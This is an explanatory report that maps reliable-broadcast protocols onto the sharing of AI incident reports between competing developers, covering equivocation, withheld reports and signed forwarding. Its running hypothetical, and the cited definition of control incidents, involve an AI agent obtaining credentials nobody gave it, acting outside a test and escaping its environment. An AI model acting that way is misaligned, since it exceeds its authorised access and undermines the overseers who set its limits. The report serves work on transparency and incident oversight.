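# Reliable broadcast as a model for sharing AI safety incident reports between competing developers

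## What is reliable broadcast, and what would it mean for incident reports?

Reliable broadcast is a problem in distributed computing, the study of separate machines that work together by exchanging messages. One machine has a message for all the others, but some of the machines, possibly including the sender, may break down or send false information. A protocol (a fixed set of rules for who sends what, and when) solves the problem if the machines that follow it either all end up with the same message or all end up with none. Engineers use such protocols to keep copies of a database or service consistent when some of the copies fail.

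AI developers have a roughly similar problem: how to guarantee that when one company has an incident, the others hear of it. Suppose that one company's model misbehaves in an internal test by obtaining credentials that nobody gave it and using them outside the test. Five rivals train their own models by similar methods, so their models may well have the same flaw. Five is a realistic number, since *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists six member companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

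At the end of 2026, the Forum's members have a voluntary agreement to share some kinds of safety information, and US guidance on incidents is also voluntary. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, refers to an "information-sharing gap in frontier AI" and proposes a standing organization to close it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) had already described the underlying collective action problem. A developer that discloses an incident damages its reputation, and it has little reason to do so if it cannot trust its competitors to disclose theirs. The theory of reliable broadcast does not solve this problem, but it is useful because computer scientists have had to define exactly what "everyone hears of it" means when some participants are unreliable.

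### Parties, faults and delay

Reliable broadcast assumes a fixed set of parties, which most papers call processes or nodes, each able to send messages to every other. For any given broadcast, everyone knows in advance which party is the sender. Bagchi's *Distributed Algorithm Primitives*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, places "send" and "receive" on a lower layer and "broadcast" and "deliver" on an upper one. A party receives a message when it arrives and delivers it when it accepts it as final under the protocol's rules. Most of the protocol's work happens between receipt and delivery. A developer that gets an incident report by email from a rival has therefore received it, but delivers it only after completing the checks the shared rules require and accepting that text as final.

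Bieniusa's *Fault-tolerance in Message-Passing Distributed Systems* points out that a sender can fail halfway through sending a message to everybody, so that some parties receive it and others do not, even on a network that never loses messages. For example, a safety lead may have emailed an incident report to only two of five rival companies when her own company's lawyers tell her to stop. Ordinary email has no mechanism for getting the report to the other three.

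In *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, Bracha and Toueg (1985) call a party correct if it follows the protocol from start to finish. This standard is strict, because a party that departs from the protocol even once is faulty, whatever its motives. A developer that sends nine required reports and withholds the tenth is therefore faulty, as is one whose tenth report got lost in a compliance queue.

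In a crash fault, a party stops and never resumes. Among AI developers, this would be a company that shuts down or leaves the sharing scheme for good. In an omission fault, a party carries on but fails to send or receive a message that the protocol requires, as when a company stays in the scheme but fails to send one report. In a Byzantine fault, a party may do anything. The typical case among developers would be equivocation, where a company gives one rival a full account and another a softened one. UT Austin's *Meet BFT* slides rank these faults from mildest to worst. Byzantine faults, the worst kind, include the others, so the first example of Byzantine behavior in NYU's lecture notes is a process that neither sends nor receives anything.

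A synchronous network has a known upper bound on how long a message takes. Parties can therefore work in rounds and know which messages to expect in each, so omissions are detectable, as Bagchi notes. An asynchronous network has no such bound, so nobody can distinguish a dead process from a slow one, as Bracha and Toueg explain.

Until some deadline binds all the developers, the asynchronous model describes AI companies more accurately. Their email is fast enough, but reports are delayed inside the company, where engineers have to notice the incident and work out what happened, and lawyers then have to clear the text. None of these steps has a natural time limit. The Frontier Model Forum asks for reporting timelines that leave room for thorough analysis, on the ground that hurried reports are unreliable. This is a fair point, though it also suits the companies that fund the Forum.

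### The three guarantees

A protocol for reliable broadcast has to provide three properties. The wording below follows UT Austin's *State-Machine Replication* for the first two.

*Validity* means that if a correct sender broadcasts a message, every correct party eventually delivers it. When a rule-following developer files an incident report, every other rule-following developer eventually ends up with it.

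*Agreement* means that if one correct party delivers a message, every correct party eventually delivers the same one. For incident reports, this means that once one rule-following developer accepts a report, every other rule-following developer eventually accepts the same text.

*Integrity* means that a correct party delivers a message at most once, and delivers a message attributed to a correct sender only if that sender broadcast it. With incident reports, no honest developer would count the same report twice, and nobody could forge a report in an honest rival's name.

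The word "eventually" in the first two properties sets no deadline. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts explains it as a promise that the event will happen after a bounded number of processing steps, however long an adversary delays the messages. Validity and agreement still hold if the fifth rival gets the report two years after the first, long after both have released the flawed model.

Definitions of integrity such as the one Lesani uses in *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* include the condition "when that sender is correct". A faulty sender can behave in any way, so the definition makes no promise about what it "really" broadcast. Integrity also doesn't require a report to be true. A developer could broadcast an exaggerated or invented report, and if everyone delivered the same report, all three properties would hold. False reports are a recognized worry in cybersecurity, where companies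 have pooled threat data for longer. *A Reputation-based Approach using Consortium Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2021) proposes tracking members' reputations to limit the damage from those who file such reports.

Agreement combines two properties. Consistency means that no two correct parties deliver different messages. Totality means that if any correct party delivers a message, they all do. Lesani illustrates the difference with an example of four processes, in which a faulty sender gives one version of a message to some of the others and a different version to the rest. Under consistent broadcast, a weaker protocol that lacks totality, two of the recipients deliver the first version and the third delivers nothing. Under reliable broadcast, the third recipient delivers the first version as well. Totality is probably the more valuable property for safety reports, because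 two rivals with conflicting accounts can at least compare them and ask questions, whereas a rival with no account does not know there is anything to ask about.

The literature has no settled names for these properties. Decentralized Thoughts uses "agreement" for consistency alone. *Why Canonical Rounds Fail for Optimal Byzantine Resilience* (2025) gives "relay" as a second name for totality. In *Good-case Early-Stopping Latency of Synchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (2023), "validity" means part of what the list above calls integrity. In *RT-ByzCast* (2018), validity requires only that some correct party deliver a correct sender's message. Agreement then ensures that the rest deliver it too, so the two properties together give the same guarantee. From here on, "agreement" covers both consistency and totality, and "relay" has its everyday sense of one developer forwarding a report to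 the others.

Reliable broadcast leaves out some things that a developer would care about. It doesn't restrict the order in which messages arrive, and it doesn't keep them secret, although incident reports are full of details that companies want to keep from competitors. *AI Security Priorities* suggests anonymization and access controls to protect such details. These methods are compatible with agreement only if the developer cuts the same passages from every copy. Cutting different passages for different rivals would be equivocation, however good the reasons.

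Reliable broadcast took its present form in the 1980s. Gabriel Bracha published his protocol at a conference in 1984 and in a journal in 1987, and between the two he published a paper with Sam Toueg, his colleague at Cornell. Earlier researchers had assumed a synchronous system, in which everyone can tell whether a broadcast has begun. Bracha and Toueg dropped that assumption and had to change the goal, because some parties might now finish before others knew that anything had started. In their version, if the sender is correct, all correct parties decide on its value. If the sender is malicious, either no correct party decides or they all decide on the same value. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024) describes the effect as a filter on bad behavior, since a faulty party can only send everyone the same message or send nothing. That is valuable for a database,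 but a competitor with an incident to hide would choose to send nothing, which breaks none of the three guarantees.

### What counts as an incident, and what counts as a report

Any scheme for sharing reports needs a rule about which events call for one. In October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA) supplied a candidate in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. An SI agent, in this usage, is a generative model plus software that lets it use tools and act, which includes the agents companies already run.

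The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, whether those limits define the task or protect human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit. The actions can happen during development, evaluation or use, and they need not affect anyone outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to do it. If an outsider plants hidden instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not in itself a control incident.

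The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which originate with an AI system, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers on its own initiative. But an agent that makes an unauthorized payment or contacts outsiders without permission may have caused a control incident without any break-in.

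A near miss is an occurrence that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not result in one. Sharing near misses matters because they can expose a weak control before anyone gets hurt. They are also the easiest events to keep quiet about, because no control incident followed.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, defines "incident" more broadly, to include attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. From here on, this report uses the narrower sense, in which the agent itself oversteps, because it best fits the case of the five rivals. When a model oversteps unprompted, developers may learn something about how everybody trains models, whereas they may learn mostly about the attacker from an attack.

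"Report" is ambiguous too. The Forum's brief of May 2026 distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in several directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Reporting is a one-way formal notice to a government body that a qualifying event has occurred, and the law usually requires it. The Forum thinks near misses belong mostly in voluntary sharing, and warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum exposes them to reporting duties. The warning is plausible, though it comes from an organization whose members would carry those duties.

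A reliable broadcast of incident reports would fall between the Forum's two categories. A specific event would trigger it, as with reporting to an authority, but it would go to competitors, as with sharing. A law that requires a developer to notify a government office does not by itself ensure that the other five companies receive any information. Below, "report" means a message meant for the other developers unless the text names an authority as the recipient.

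### The mapping

The table sets the two vocabularies side by side.

| In the theory | Among AI developers |
|---|---|
| Party | A developer |
| Sender | The developer whose system was involved in the incident |
| Message | The incident report |
| (no counterpart) | The incident or near miss: the event that should cause a broadcast |
| Deliver | Accept a report as final under the shared rules |
| Correct party | A developer that follows the sharing rules throughout |
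| Crash fault | A developer shuts down or leaves the scheme for good |
| Omission fault | A developer fails to send or pass on a report that the rules require |
| Byzantine fault | Any departure from the rules, including equivocation |
| Message delay | Time spent on detection, analysis and legal clearance, plus transmission |

This is an analogy made for this analysis. Neither the Forum nor the US agencies describe their arrangements this way, and no published work seems to have made the same mapping, though several papers come close. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) uses the most similar vocabulary, but its unreliable parties are AI modules inside one system. Four models might receive the same input and vote on an answer, so that the other three can outvote one bad model. The setting is more similar in *Ruminations on Domain-Based Reliable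 Broadcast*, for which Frølund and Pedone, working at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, studied reliable broadcast across separate administrative domains, such as businesses trading with one another, where trust does not extend beyond each domain. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing labs that each decide whether to disclose private evidence of danger to the other, but it uses game theory and does not treat them as parties to a broadcast protocol.

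The analogy is weakest in the row with no counterpart. Every definition above starts when a sender broadcasts, and none specifies what should prompt it to broadcast. This hardly matters in a computer, where a programmer writes the code that triggers the broadcast, but someone at a company has to decide whether an event qualifies. The word "significant" in the US definition leaves much of that decision to the person's judgment, and the agencies list severity scores as future work. Two careful and honest developers could read the same test log and disagree about whether to file a report.

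A second weak spot is the assumption about how many parties can be faulty at once. Bracha's protocol works only if fewer than a third of them are. That is a reasonable assumption for machines that fail independently, and deVadoss and Artzt recommend building their modules from different designs and training data so that one flaw does not make them all fail together. Competing AI companies have different designs but much the same incentives, so if one benefits from hiding a certain kind of incident, the other five may well benefit too.

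## How would a broadcast protocol get one report to every developer?

In Bracha's protocol, the recipients of a message tell one another what they received before any of them accepts it. Suppose six developers run it, with S as the sender and A to E as its five rivals. At most one of the six is faulty (n = 6 and f = 1 in the usual notation), and nobody knows in advance which one. Messages between correct developers eventually arrive, and a recipient can always tell who sent a message.

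### The protocol and its thresholds

The protocol has three kinds of message, called INIT, ECHO and READY. In the original, all three carry the full text. Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues (2001), in *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols*, shortened the last two by replacing the text with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from it. Finding two texts with the same hash is practically impossible, so a hash is enough to identify a report. With hashes, the protocol has four steps:

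1. S sends the report to everyone in an INIT.
2. Each developer that receives the INIT, including S itself, sends everyone an ECHO containing the report's hash. It does this once, for the first version it gets.
3. A developer sends everyone a READY once it has counted four matching ECHOs or two matching READYs, its own included.
4. A developer delivers the report once it has counted three matching READYs. If it has only the hash, it first asks the others for the text.

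*Order Fairness Evaluation of DAG-based ledgers* (2025), a paper about blockchains, gives the general formulas. A developer sends a READY after receiving ⌊(n + f)/2⌋ + 1 ECHOs (the half brackets mean rounding down) or f + 1 READYs, and delivers the report after receiving 2f + 1 READYs. With six developers (n) and one fault (f), these thresholds are four, two and three. Published versions differ a little. The one on Decentralized Thoughts waits for n − f messages, or five in this example, where the paper's version waits for four ECHOs or three READYs.

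The threshold of four ECHOs prevents correct developers from accepting different versions of a report. Any two groups of four developers out of six share at least two members, because 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. At most one developer can be faulty, so at least one shared member is correct, and a correct developer sends only one ECHO. Four developers therefore can't echo a full account while four echo a softened one. A developer can also send a READY after receiving two READYs for the same version. This is safe because at least one of the two comes from a correct developer, and the first correct developer to send a READY for any version must have counted four ECHOs for it.

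The READY thresholds ensure that if A delivers the report, every correct developer eventually does too. A delivers only after counting three READYs, and at least two of those came from correct developers, who sent them to everyone. Every correct developer therefore eventually counts two READYs and sends its own, which gives all of them enough to deliver.

*On Bracha Reliable Broadcast*, a set of study notes, shows what happens without the two-READY shortcut. Applied to six developers, its example starts with a faulty S, which sends its INIT to A, B and C but its own ECHO and READY only to A and B. A and B each count four ECHOs and three READYs, so they deliver. C, D and E each count only three ECHOs and two READYs, so without the shortcut they wait forever.

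### Why six developers can tolerate only one fault

With two faulty developers out of six, four ECHOs are no longer enough, because two groups of four might share only the two faulty developers. The formula requires five ECHOs. But only four developers are correct, so the two faulty ones could block every honest report by not sending ECHOs. In general, the correct developers can reach the ECHO threshold on their own only if n − f is greater than (n + f)/2, which simplifies to n > 3f.

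Bracha and Toueg proved that no protocol can get around this limit in an asynchronous network. In their argument, applied to six developers, S and A are faulty. They behave towards B and C as if the report were the full account, and towards D and E as if it were the softened one. Messages between these two pairs are very slow. B and C can't wait for D and E, who might be the faulty ones and never send anything, so B and C deliver the full account. For the same reason, D and E deliver the softened one. Signatures wouldn't help, because S can sign both versions.

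The protocol would tolerate one faulty developer out of six, or two out of seven. Both margins are thin for companies that share a motive to keep incidents quiet.

### Three runs

In the first run, S is honest and E is faulty. S sends its report, but its email to D is delayed for a month. S, A, B and C each send an ECHO, which makes four, and then a READY. E can refuse to take part or send an ECHO for an invented text, but a single false ECHO has no effect. D counts the ECHOs and READYs from the others, sends its own READY, and has enough to deliver before the original email arrives. D has only the hash, so it asks for the text and checks any copy it receives against the hash. At least three correct developers have the text, because at most one of the four ECHOs was false. The version by Cachin and colleagues waits for five ECHOs so that asking any three parties is enough. With four ECHOs,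 D has to ask everybody, which is easy in a group of six.

In the second run, S is faulty. It sends a full account of its incident to A, B and C and a softened one to D and E. The full account gets three ECHOs and the softened one gets two. S can add its own ECHO to either, but the softened account would still have only three of the four it needs, so nobody can deliver it. The full account can reach four. Suppose S tries to isolate A by sending the deciding ECHO to A alone. A then sends a READY. If S does nothing more, nobody delivers. If S also sends a READY to any one of the other four rivals, that rival has two READYs and sends its own. Every rival then has two READYs from correct developers, so all five send READY and deliver the full account, including D and E, which received the softened one.

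So no two correct developers deliver different versions, but the version they deliver may not be the truthful one. If S had sent the softened version to A, B, C and D and the full account only to E, the first four would have sent ECHOs for the softened version. Under the protocol's rules, all five would then have delivered it, even though E had received the full account.

In the third run, S tells only A and B, as when the safety lead's lawyers stop her after two emails. A and B send ECHOs, and even if S adds its own, that makes only three, too few for any correct developer to send a READY. A READY from S alone isn't enough to make the others send theirs, so nobody delivers. *Atomic Read/Write Memory in Signature-free Byzantine Asynchronous Message-passing Systems* (2016) notes in its account of Bracha's algorithm that the correct parties may never deliver a message that a faulty sender broadcast.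 If the safety lead had reached four rivals before the lawyers stopped her, all five would have delivered.

Agreement holds in the third run because nobody delivers the report, which "all or none" allows. This is a good result in a replicated database, where a program ignores any message it has not delivered, so every copy of the data stays the same. But engineers at A and B can't ignore a report they have already read. They can check their own models for the flaw, while C, D and E have only two hashes. If the ECHOs carried the full text, as in Bracha's original, C, D and E would have read the report too, but still nobody would have delivered it. C, D and E also never find out that the broadcast has failed, because in an asynchronous network more ECHOs could always be on their way.

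### Forwarding signed reports

A much simpler scheme does better in the third run. S signs its report, and when a developer receives a signed report it has not seen before, it delivers the report and forwards it to all the others.

The scheme depends on digital signatures. A developer signs a report with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *uBFT* (2022), a paper on fast replication, contrasts signatures with message authentication codes, which take less computation and show the recipient who sent a message, but don't let the recipient prove it to anyone else. With a signature, C can accept a report from B and be certain that S wrote it, even if C does not trust B.

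Kleppmann and Howard (2020) proved in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* that a scheme of this kind works with any number of faulty parties. The main condition is that the correct parties can reach one another, directly or through other correct parties. If two of them could communicate only through faulty parties, the faulty parties could block every message between them. Six companies that have one another's email addresses meet this condition.

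In the third run, A and B forward what they received, so all five rivals get the report. One correct recipient is enough, so they would all still get it if A kept the report to itself and only B forwarded it. Neither this scheme nor Bracha's works if the sender tells nobody.

In the second run, A, B and C forward the full account, D and E forward the softened one, and everybody ends up with both. Jacob, Bayreuther and Hartenstein (2021), in *On Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Environments*, point out that a sender that gives out two versions has in effect sent two separate messages, each to only some of the recipients. Forwarding gets each message to the recipients who missed it, just as it would if there were only one.

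The two versions together also prove that S signed conflicting reports, since nobody else could have signed either of them. In *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017), honest parties likewise forward the leader's proposals to one another to detect conflicting ones. Bracha's protocol doesn't use signatures, so D can see from the ECHOs that others received a different text but has no proof to show a regulator.

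Forwarding can fail by accident, so Kleppmann and Howard have the parties compare their collections from time to time and fill in what is missing. The parties compare hashes rather than report numbers, because a faulty S can issue two different reports numbered 7. If C received one and D the other, both would have S's reports 1 to 7 and would wrongly believe that their collections matched. Each new message also contains the hashes of the latest messages its sender had seen, so a developer that finds an unfamiliar hash in a report knows that it has missed a message and can ask for it.

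### Which scheme suits incident reports?

Bracha's protocol requires the developers to agree on a single text, and if they can't, they get none. Forwarding avoids the n > 3f limit by dropping that requirement and treating each version of a report as a separate message. Totality then holds for every version that any correct developer accepts. Consistency holds only in a looser sense, because the correct developers end up with the same collection of reports but those reports may contradict each other.

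Some applications can't tolerate contradictions. Kleppmann and Howard give the example of a cryptocurrency, where an account may have enough money for either of two payments but not both, so the parties have to choose between them. Incident reports don't create this problem, because adding one never makes another invalid. Even two conflicting reports are more useful to a safety team than none, since the team still learns roughly where to look in its own models. Forwarding is therefore the better scheme for incident reports, and the case for it is stronger because several companies are likely to be faulty at once.

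The most practical drawback is that honest corrections look like equivocation. First reports of an incident are often wrong in some details, and a developer that corrects its report will have signed two different accounts. The rules would therefore need to require each correction to include the hash of the report it replaces. Two different signed texts would then prove equivocation only if both were labeled as the same edition of the same report.

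With forwarding, a developer also never knows whether the text it has is final. The other correct developers will get the same report, but a conflicting version may still arrive later. In Bracha's protocol, a developer that delivers a report knows that no correct developer will ever deliver a different version. That guarantee would matter if a report triggered a joint action, such as all six companies suspending use of a tool on the same day, because each would want to be sure that the others were acting on the same text.

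Kleppmann and Howard suggest a way to combine the two methods. An auction can collect bids without voting and use a voting protocol only to decide the winner. Developers could likewise forward reports freely and vote only on the few things that need a single answer, such as an official severity rating. The vote would still work only if fewer than a third of the developers were faulty, but reports would get through even if the vote failed.

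### False and mistaken reports

Neither scheme checks whether a report is true. A signature proves only that S wrote it, and S may have invented the incident, hoping its rivals will spend a month looking for a flaw that doesn't exist.

Cachin and colleagues offer a partial answer called external validity. The parties agree in advance on a test that each can run on a proposed value and an accompanying proof, typically a digital signature that everyone can check. A correct party accepts only values that pass. Cachin and colleagues introduced this condition for agreement protocols, in which the parties choose one value from several proposals. *Reaching Consensus for Asynchronous Distributed Key Generation* (2021) adds it to reliable broadcast using a shared function that returns 1 for an acceptable message and 0 for any other, and a correct party delivers only messages that pass.

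For an incident report, the test could check that the report names the model and the date, states which limit the agent overstepped, includes the relevant logs, and has the signature of an authorized person at the company. The test must be mechanical enough to give every developer the same result, so it can't depend on whether a developer's engineers find the report credible. A's engineers might accept a report that B's reject, and then one correct developer would deliver it and another would not. The test therefore can't include most of what people mean by judging whether a report is true. For example, a program that confirms logs are attached can't detect whether somebody edited them first.

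The test could also require a signature from an outside reviewer who has examined the evidence. Developers would then have to trust the reviewer instead of S, and the review would take time. Software security offers a close comparison. Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in open-source programs and keeps a public dashboard of the results. By November 2, 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or about 94%. The other 367 were mistakes, although nobody had a motive to invent them, so even entirely honest developers should expect some wrong reports.

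According to the dashboard, human review limits the pace. Anthropic has sent another 3,225 findings directly to the software's maintainers without the outside check, and notes there that some may be false positives. Incident reports should be much rarer than software flaws, so review might keep up better. Still, a sensible rule would use both routes for incidents too, by forwarding the signed report at once, marked as unreviewed, and sending the reviewer's signature afterwards. The required test would then cover only the report's form.

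### Sending the details to fewer developers

An incident report detailed enough to be useful may also be dangerous. If it explains how an agent got out of its test environment, it may describe an exploitable weakness in the developer's systems or in widely used software. Full delivery gives that description to six companies, any of which could leak it. Contractual limits on use, such as the Forum's, can discourage misuse but can't prevent a leak.

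Cachin and colleagues describe a protocol in which the sender encrypts a message so that decrypting it requires contributions from f + 1 parties, which would be two of the six developers. Correct parties contribute only once delivery is certain, so a faulty party can't read the message early on its own. In the third run, this would prevent A and B from reading a report that nobody delivers, but that would be worse for safety because nobody would ever read the report. Once delivery is certain, everyone can read the whole text, so the protocol doesn't keep dangerous details within a smaller group.

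A more promising approach is to split the report. Everyone gets a short header, which might give the developer's name, the date, the type of incident and when the details will be released. Everyone also gets a cryptographic commitment, which can be a hash of the full details together with a long random number. The random number stops a rival from guessing likely details and hashing each guess until one matches. The details go only to those who need them immediately.

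Both halves of this are already in use for software flaws. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, began a trial of public headers in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the date its 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). Willis calls the header "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Companies that build on the affected product learn early that somebody has reported a flaw in it, whether or not a fix exists yet. Their position is much like that of rival developers who train their models by similar methods. Google Project Zero was still adding entries to *Reporting Transparency*, the page that lists these headers, in November 2026.

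Anthropic's dashboard supplies the commitments in a ledger of 7,349 hashes, one for each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts with only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity after notifying the maintainers, and the project name and type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then check the published details against the hash. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays in the ledger with a note. The dates are weaker evidence, because they come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. This weakness would matter less among six developers, since each recipient would have its own record of when a commitment arrived.

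With a split report, agreement covers only the header and the commitment. If one correct developer accepts them, every other correct developer eventually gets the same ones. Agreement doesn't cover the details, which most developers may not see for months, but the commitment gives them a form of consistency. If S shows the details to A in March and to D in June, both can check them against the hash, so S can't show A and D different versions unnoticed. If S committed to each passage separately, it could withhold different passages from different rivals, and each rival could still check the passages it had.

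A commitment does not guarantee that the details will come out. S could miss the agreed date, or could have committed to nonsense. One remedy is for S to give the details to at least two rivals immediately, and for them to sign a statement that they hold a readable report matching the hash. The other developers treat the header as incomplete until two signatures arrive. If at most one of the six developers is faulty, at least one of the signers is correct and can release the details on the agreed date, even if S has changed its mind.

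## What does agreement mean when the sender says nothing?

Suppose that one of S's models causes a control incident in March and S decides not to report it. S never sends the other five developers anything about it, so none of them ever delivers a report. This run satisfies all three guarantees of reliable broadcast, and the proof is short:

- Validity requires every correct party to deliver what a correct sender broadcasts. S broadcast nothing, so nobody has anything to deliver.
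- Agreement applies once a correct party has delivered a message. No party has, so agreement requires nothing of the others.
- Integrity forbids a party to deliver a message twice, or to deliver one that its correct sender never broadcast. A party that delivers nothing does neither.

Logicians call this vacuous truth. A rule of the form "if this happens, that must follow" holds whenever "this" never happens.

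The result also holds under a slightly different definition of validity. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) require only that a correct sender eventually deliver its own message, and the same run satisfies that requirement. They also treat vacuous cases as routine. When they prove that no two processes in one of their algorithms decide differently, they begin by noting that the claim is trivially true if no process ever decides.

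The definition includes validity to exclude useless protocols. The course notes *Lecture 9* point out that without it, consistency would be trivial to achieve, since the parties could ignore the sender and always output the same fixed value. Validity therefore excludes any protocol that loses a correct sender's messages, but it does not require the sender to have a message. This is right for a database, because a server with no update to announce should send nothing.

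### Two ways to suppress a report

A developer can suppress a report by never starting the protocol, or by starting it and then leaving out some of the messages.

If S never starts a broadcast, whether it counts as correct depends on which rules are applied. A broadcast protocol's instructions begin when a party has something to broadcast, so S is correct under the protocol as long as it handles the other developers' reports properly. The wider sharing rules also require a developer to file a report when a control incident occurs, and S is faulty by that standard. The proof is the same in both cases, because validity applies only when a correct sender broadcasts, and agreement applies only once a correct party has delivered a report, which hasn't happened here.

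The definition in Katz's *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (2021) looks stricter. The sender "begins holding input", and if the sender is honest, all honest parties must output that input. The duty applies whenever the sender has a message, so an honest developer with a report could not withhold it. However, the definition assumes that the sender has an input and that everyone knows there is one, so the other parties are uncertain only about its content. S's rivals don't know whether there is a message at all.

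The second way to suppress a report is to stop partway through sending it, as when the safety lead's lawyers intervene after two emails. S has omitted three of the protocol's five messages, which is an omission fault. Here the guarantees affect the outcome by ensuring that either all the correct developers deliver the report or none do.

With forwarding, a single correct recipient is enough to get the report to all the others. S can no longer warn one rival and hide the incident from the rest, but it can still tell nobody at all. Forwarding may even do harm, because a developer that would have warned one trusted competitor in confidence might now prefer to say nothing.

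### Agreement about reports, not about incidents

Suppose the six developers have 20 control incidents in a year and report 12 of them. Agreement ensures that every correct developer ends up with the same 12 reports. If the developers compare hashes, as Kleppmann and Howard recommend, their collections will match exactly, but the other eight incidents will be missing from all of them. A perfect match is good evidence that forwarding works but no evidence that the records are complete, and a board member or regulator could easily confuse the two.

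Ordinary agreement applies only after a correct party delivers a message. If A delivers a report, acts on it and then leaves the scheme without forwarding it, A is faulty and the others may never get the report. *Terminating Reliable Broadcast*, a set of slides from the Swiss university EPFL, defines a stronger property called uniform agreement, under which every correct party must deliver a message if any party, correct or faulty, delivers it. This still requires nothing when no party delivers a message.

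S does not deliver a report merely by knowing about its own incident or describing it in an internal memo. Delivery is a step in the protocol, and integrity permits it only after the sender has broadcast. S has not broadcast, so it has delivered nothing, and uniform agreement does not require anyone else to deliver a report either. Uniform agreement is also realistic only for faults milder than Byzantine ones, since no protocol can control what a Byzantine party accepts as final.

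### Five causes of silence

When S's rivals hear nothing, there are at least five possible reasons.

| Cause of silence | What happened at S | Is S at fault under the sharing rules? |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | S's agents stayed within their limits | No |
| Incident not noticed | An agent overstepped and S's monitoring missed it | Only if the rules set a standard for monitoring |
| Incident judged below the threshold | Staff saw the event and decided that it was not significant | Only if the judgment was dishonest or unreasonable |
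| Slow report | S is still investigating, or its lawyers are still clearing the text | Not until a deadline passes |
| Withheld report | S knows that the event qualifies and has decided not to report it | Yes |

The rivals observe the same thing in all five cases. If the incident comes to light later, a developer that withheld its report can claim that it was still investigating or that the event had seemed minor. Both claims are hard to refute, because investigations do take time and "significant" is a matter of judgment. The rivals also can't tell which remedy they need, because that depends on the cause. Better monitoring would help with unnoticed incidents and a clearer definition of "significant" would help with misjudged ones, but neither would help with withheld reports.

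However long C waits, it can't conclude that S's report is missing, because "eventually" sets no deadline. If C begins to suspect in June that S had an incident in March, for all C knows, S's report could still arrive tomorrow.

Engineers often get around this problem with time-outs. In one scheme that Chandra and Toueg describe, every party regularly sends the others a message to show that it is still running. If A hears nothing from S for a set period, A adds S to a list of suspects. If a message from S then arrives, A removes S from the list and waits longer for S in future. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, A eventually stops suspecting parties that are merely slow.

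Among AI developers, such a scheme would detect only a company that had shut down or left, because S could send its "still running" message every Monday while withholding a report. The other developers would also know without a protocol if a large AI company had shut down.

### A protocol that gives a verdict on silence

Terminating reliable broadcast is a stronger version of the problem that adds a fourth property, termination. It requires every correct party to eventually deliver exactly one message, even if a faulty sender sends nothing. In that case, every correct party delivers a special message, which UT Austin's slides abbreviate to SF, for "sender faulty". Correct parties never deliver SF when the sender is correct and has broadcast its message.

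The standard solution is the Dolev-Strong protocol, which Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong published in 1983. It uses digital signatures and rounds of fixed length, and it needs f + 1 rounds to tolerate f faulty parties. Suppose that each round lasts one day and that the six developers want to tolerate two faults, so that the protocol takes three days:

1. On day 1, S signs its report and sends it to everyone.
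2. A developer that receives a text on day k records it only if the text has valid signatures from k different developers, including S.
3. The day after recording a text, a developer adds its own signature and sends the text to everyone.
4. At the end of day 3, a developer that has recorded exactly one text delivers it. A developer that has recorded none, or more than one, delivers SF.

In Katz's version, each developer forwards at most two texts, because two different texts signed by S are enough to show that S is faulty.

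Without the rising number of signatures, a faulty sender could stay silent until the last day and then send its report to only some of the others. They would have no time left to forward it, so they would deliver the report while the rest delivered SF.

Suppose S and A are both faulty and try this on B. On day 3, B will record a text only if it has three signatures. S and A can supply two, so the third must come from a correct developer, which would have recorded the text earlier and sent it to everyone. If S and A instead give B a text with two signatures on day 2, B records it, adds its own signature as the third, and sends it to C, D and E on day 3. If the protocol had stopped after two days, B would have delivered the report and the other three correct developers would have delivered SF.

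Bracha's protocol requires n > 3f, so it tolerates only one faulty developer out of six. Dolev-Strong avoids this limit because the parties have signatures and can rely on messages arriving on time. Katz describes a version that takes n − 1 rounds, or five for the six developers, and works even if only one party is honest.

The protocol assumes that correct parties do all their forwarding. *BAR Primer*, by Clement, Li and colleagues, shows that a self-interested party that loses a little with every message it sends does better by forwarding to fewer of the others. If several parties do this, agreement can fail. An AI company is unlikely to skip forwarding just to save on emails. A more relevant difference is that the paper's model gives the sender an extra benefit when the others deliver its message, whereas S would prefer that nobody deliver a damaging report.

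### Why unscheduled incidents don't fit

Chandra and Toueg state that no protocol can solve terminating reliable broadcast in an asynchronous system, where delays have no limit, even if at most one party may crash. They make an exception for systems with a crash detector that eventually identifies every crashed party and never reports a running one as crashed.

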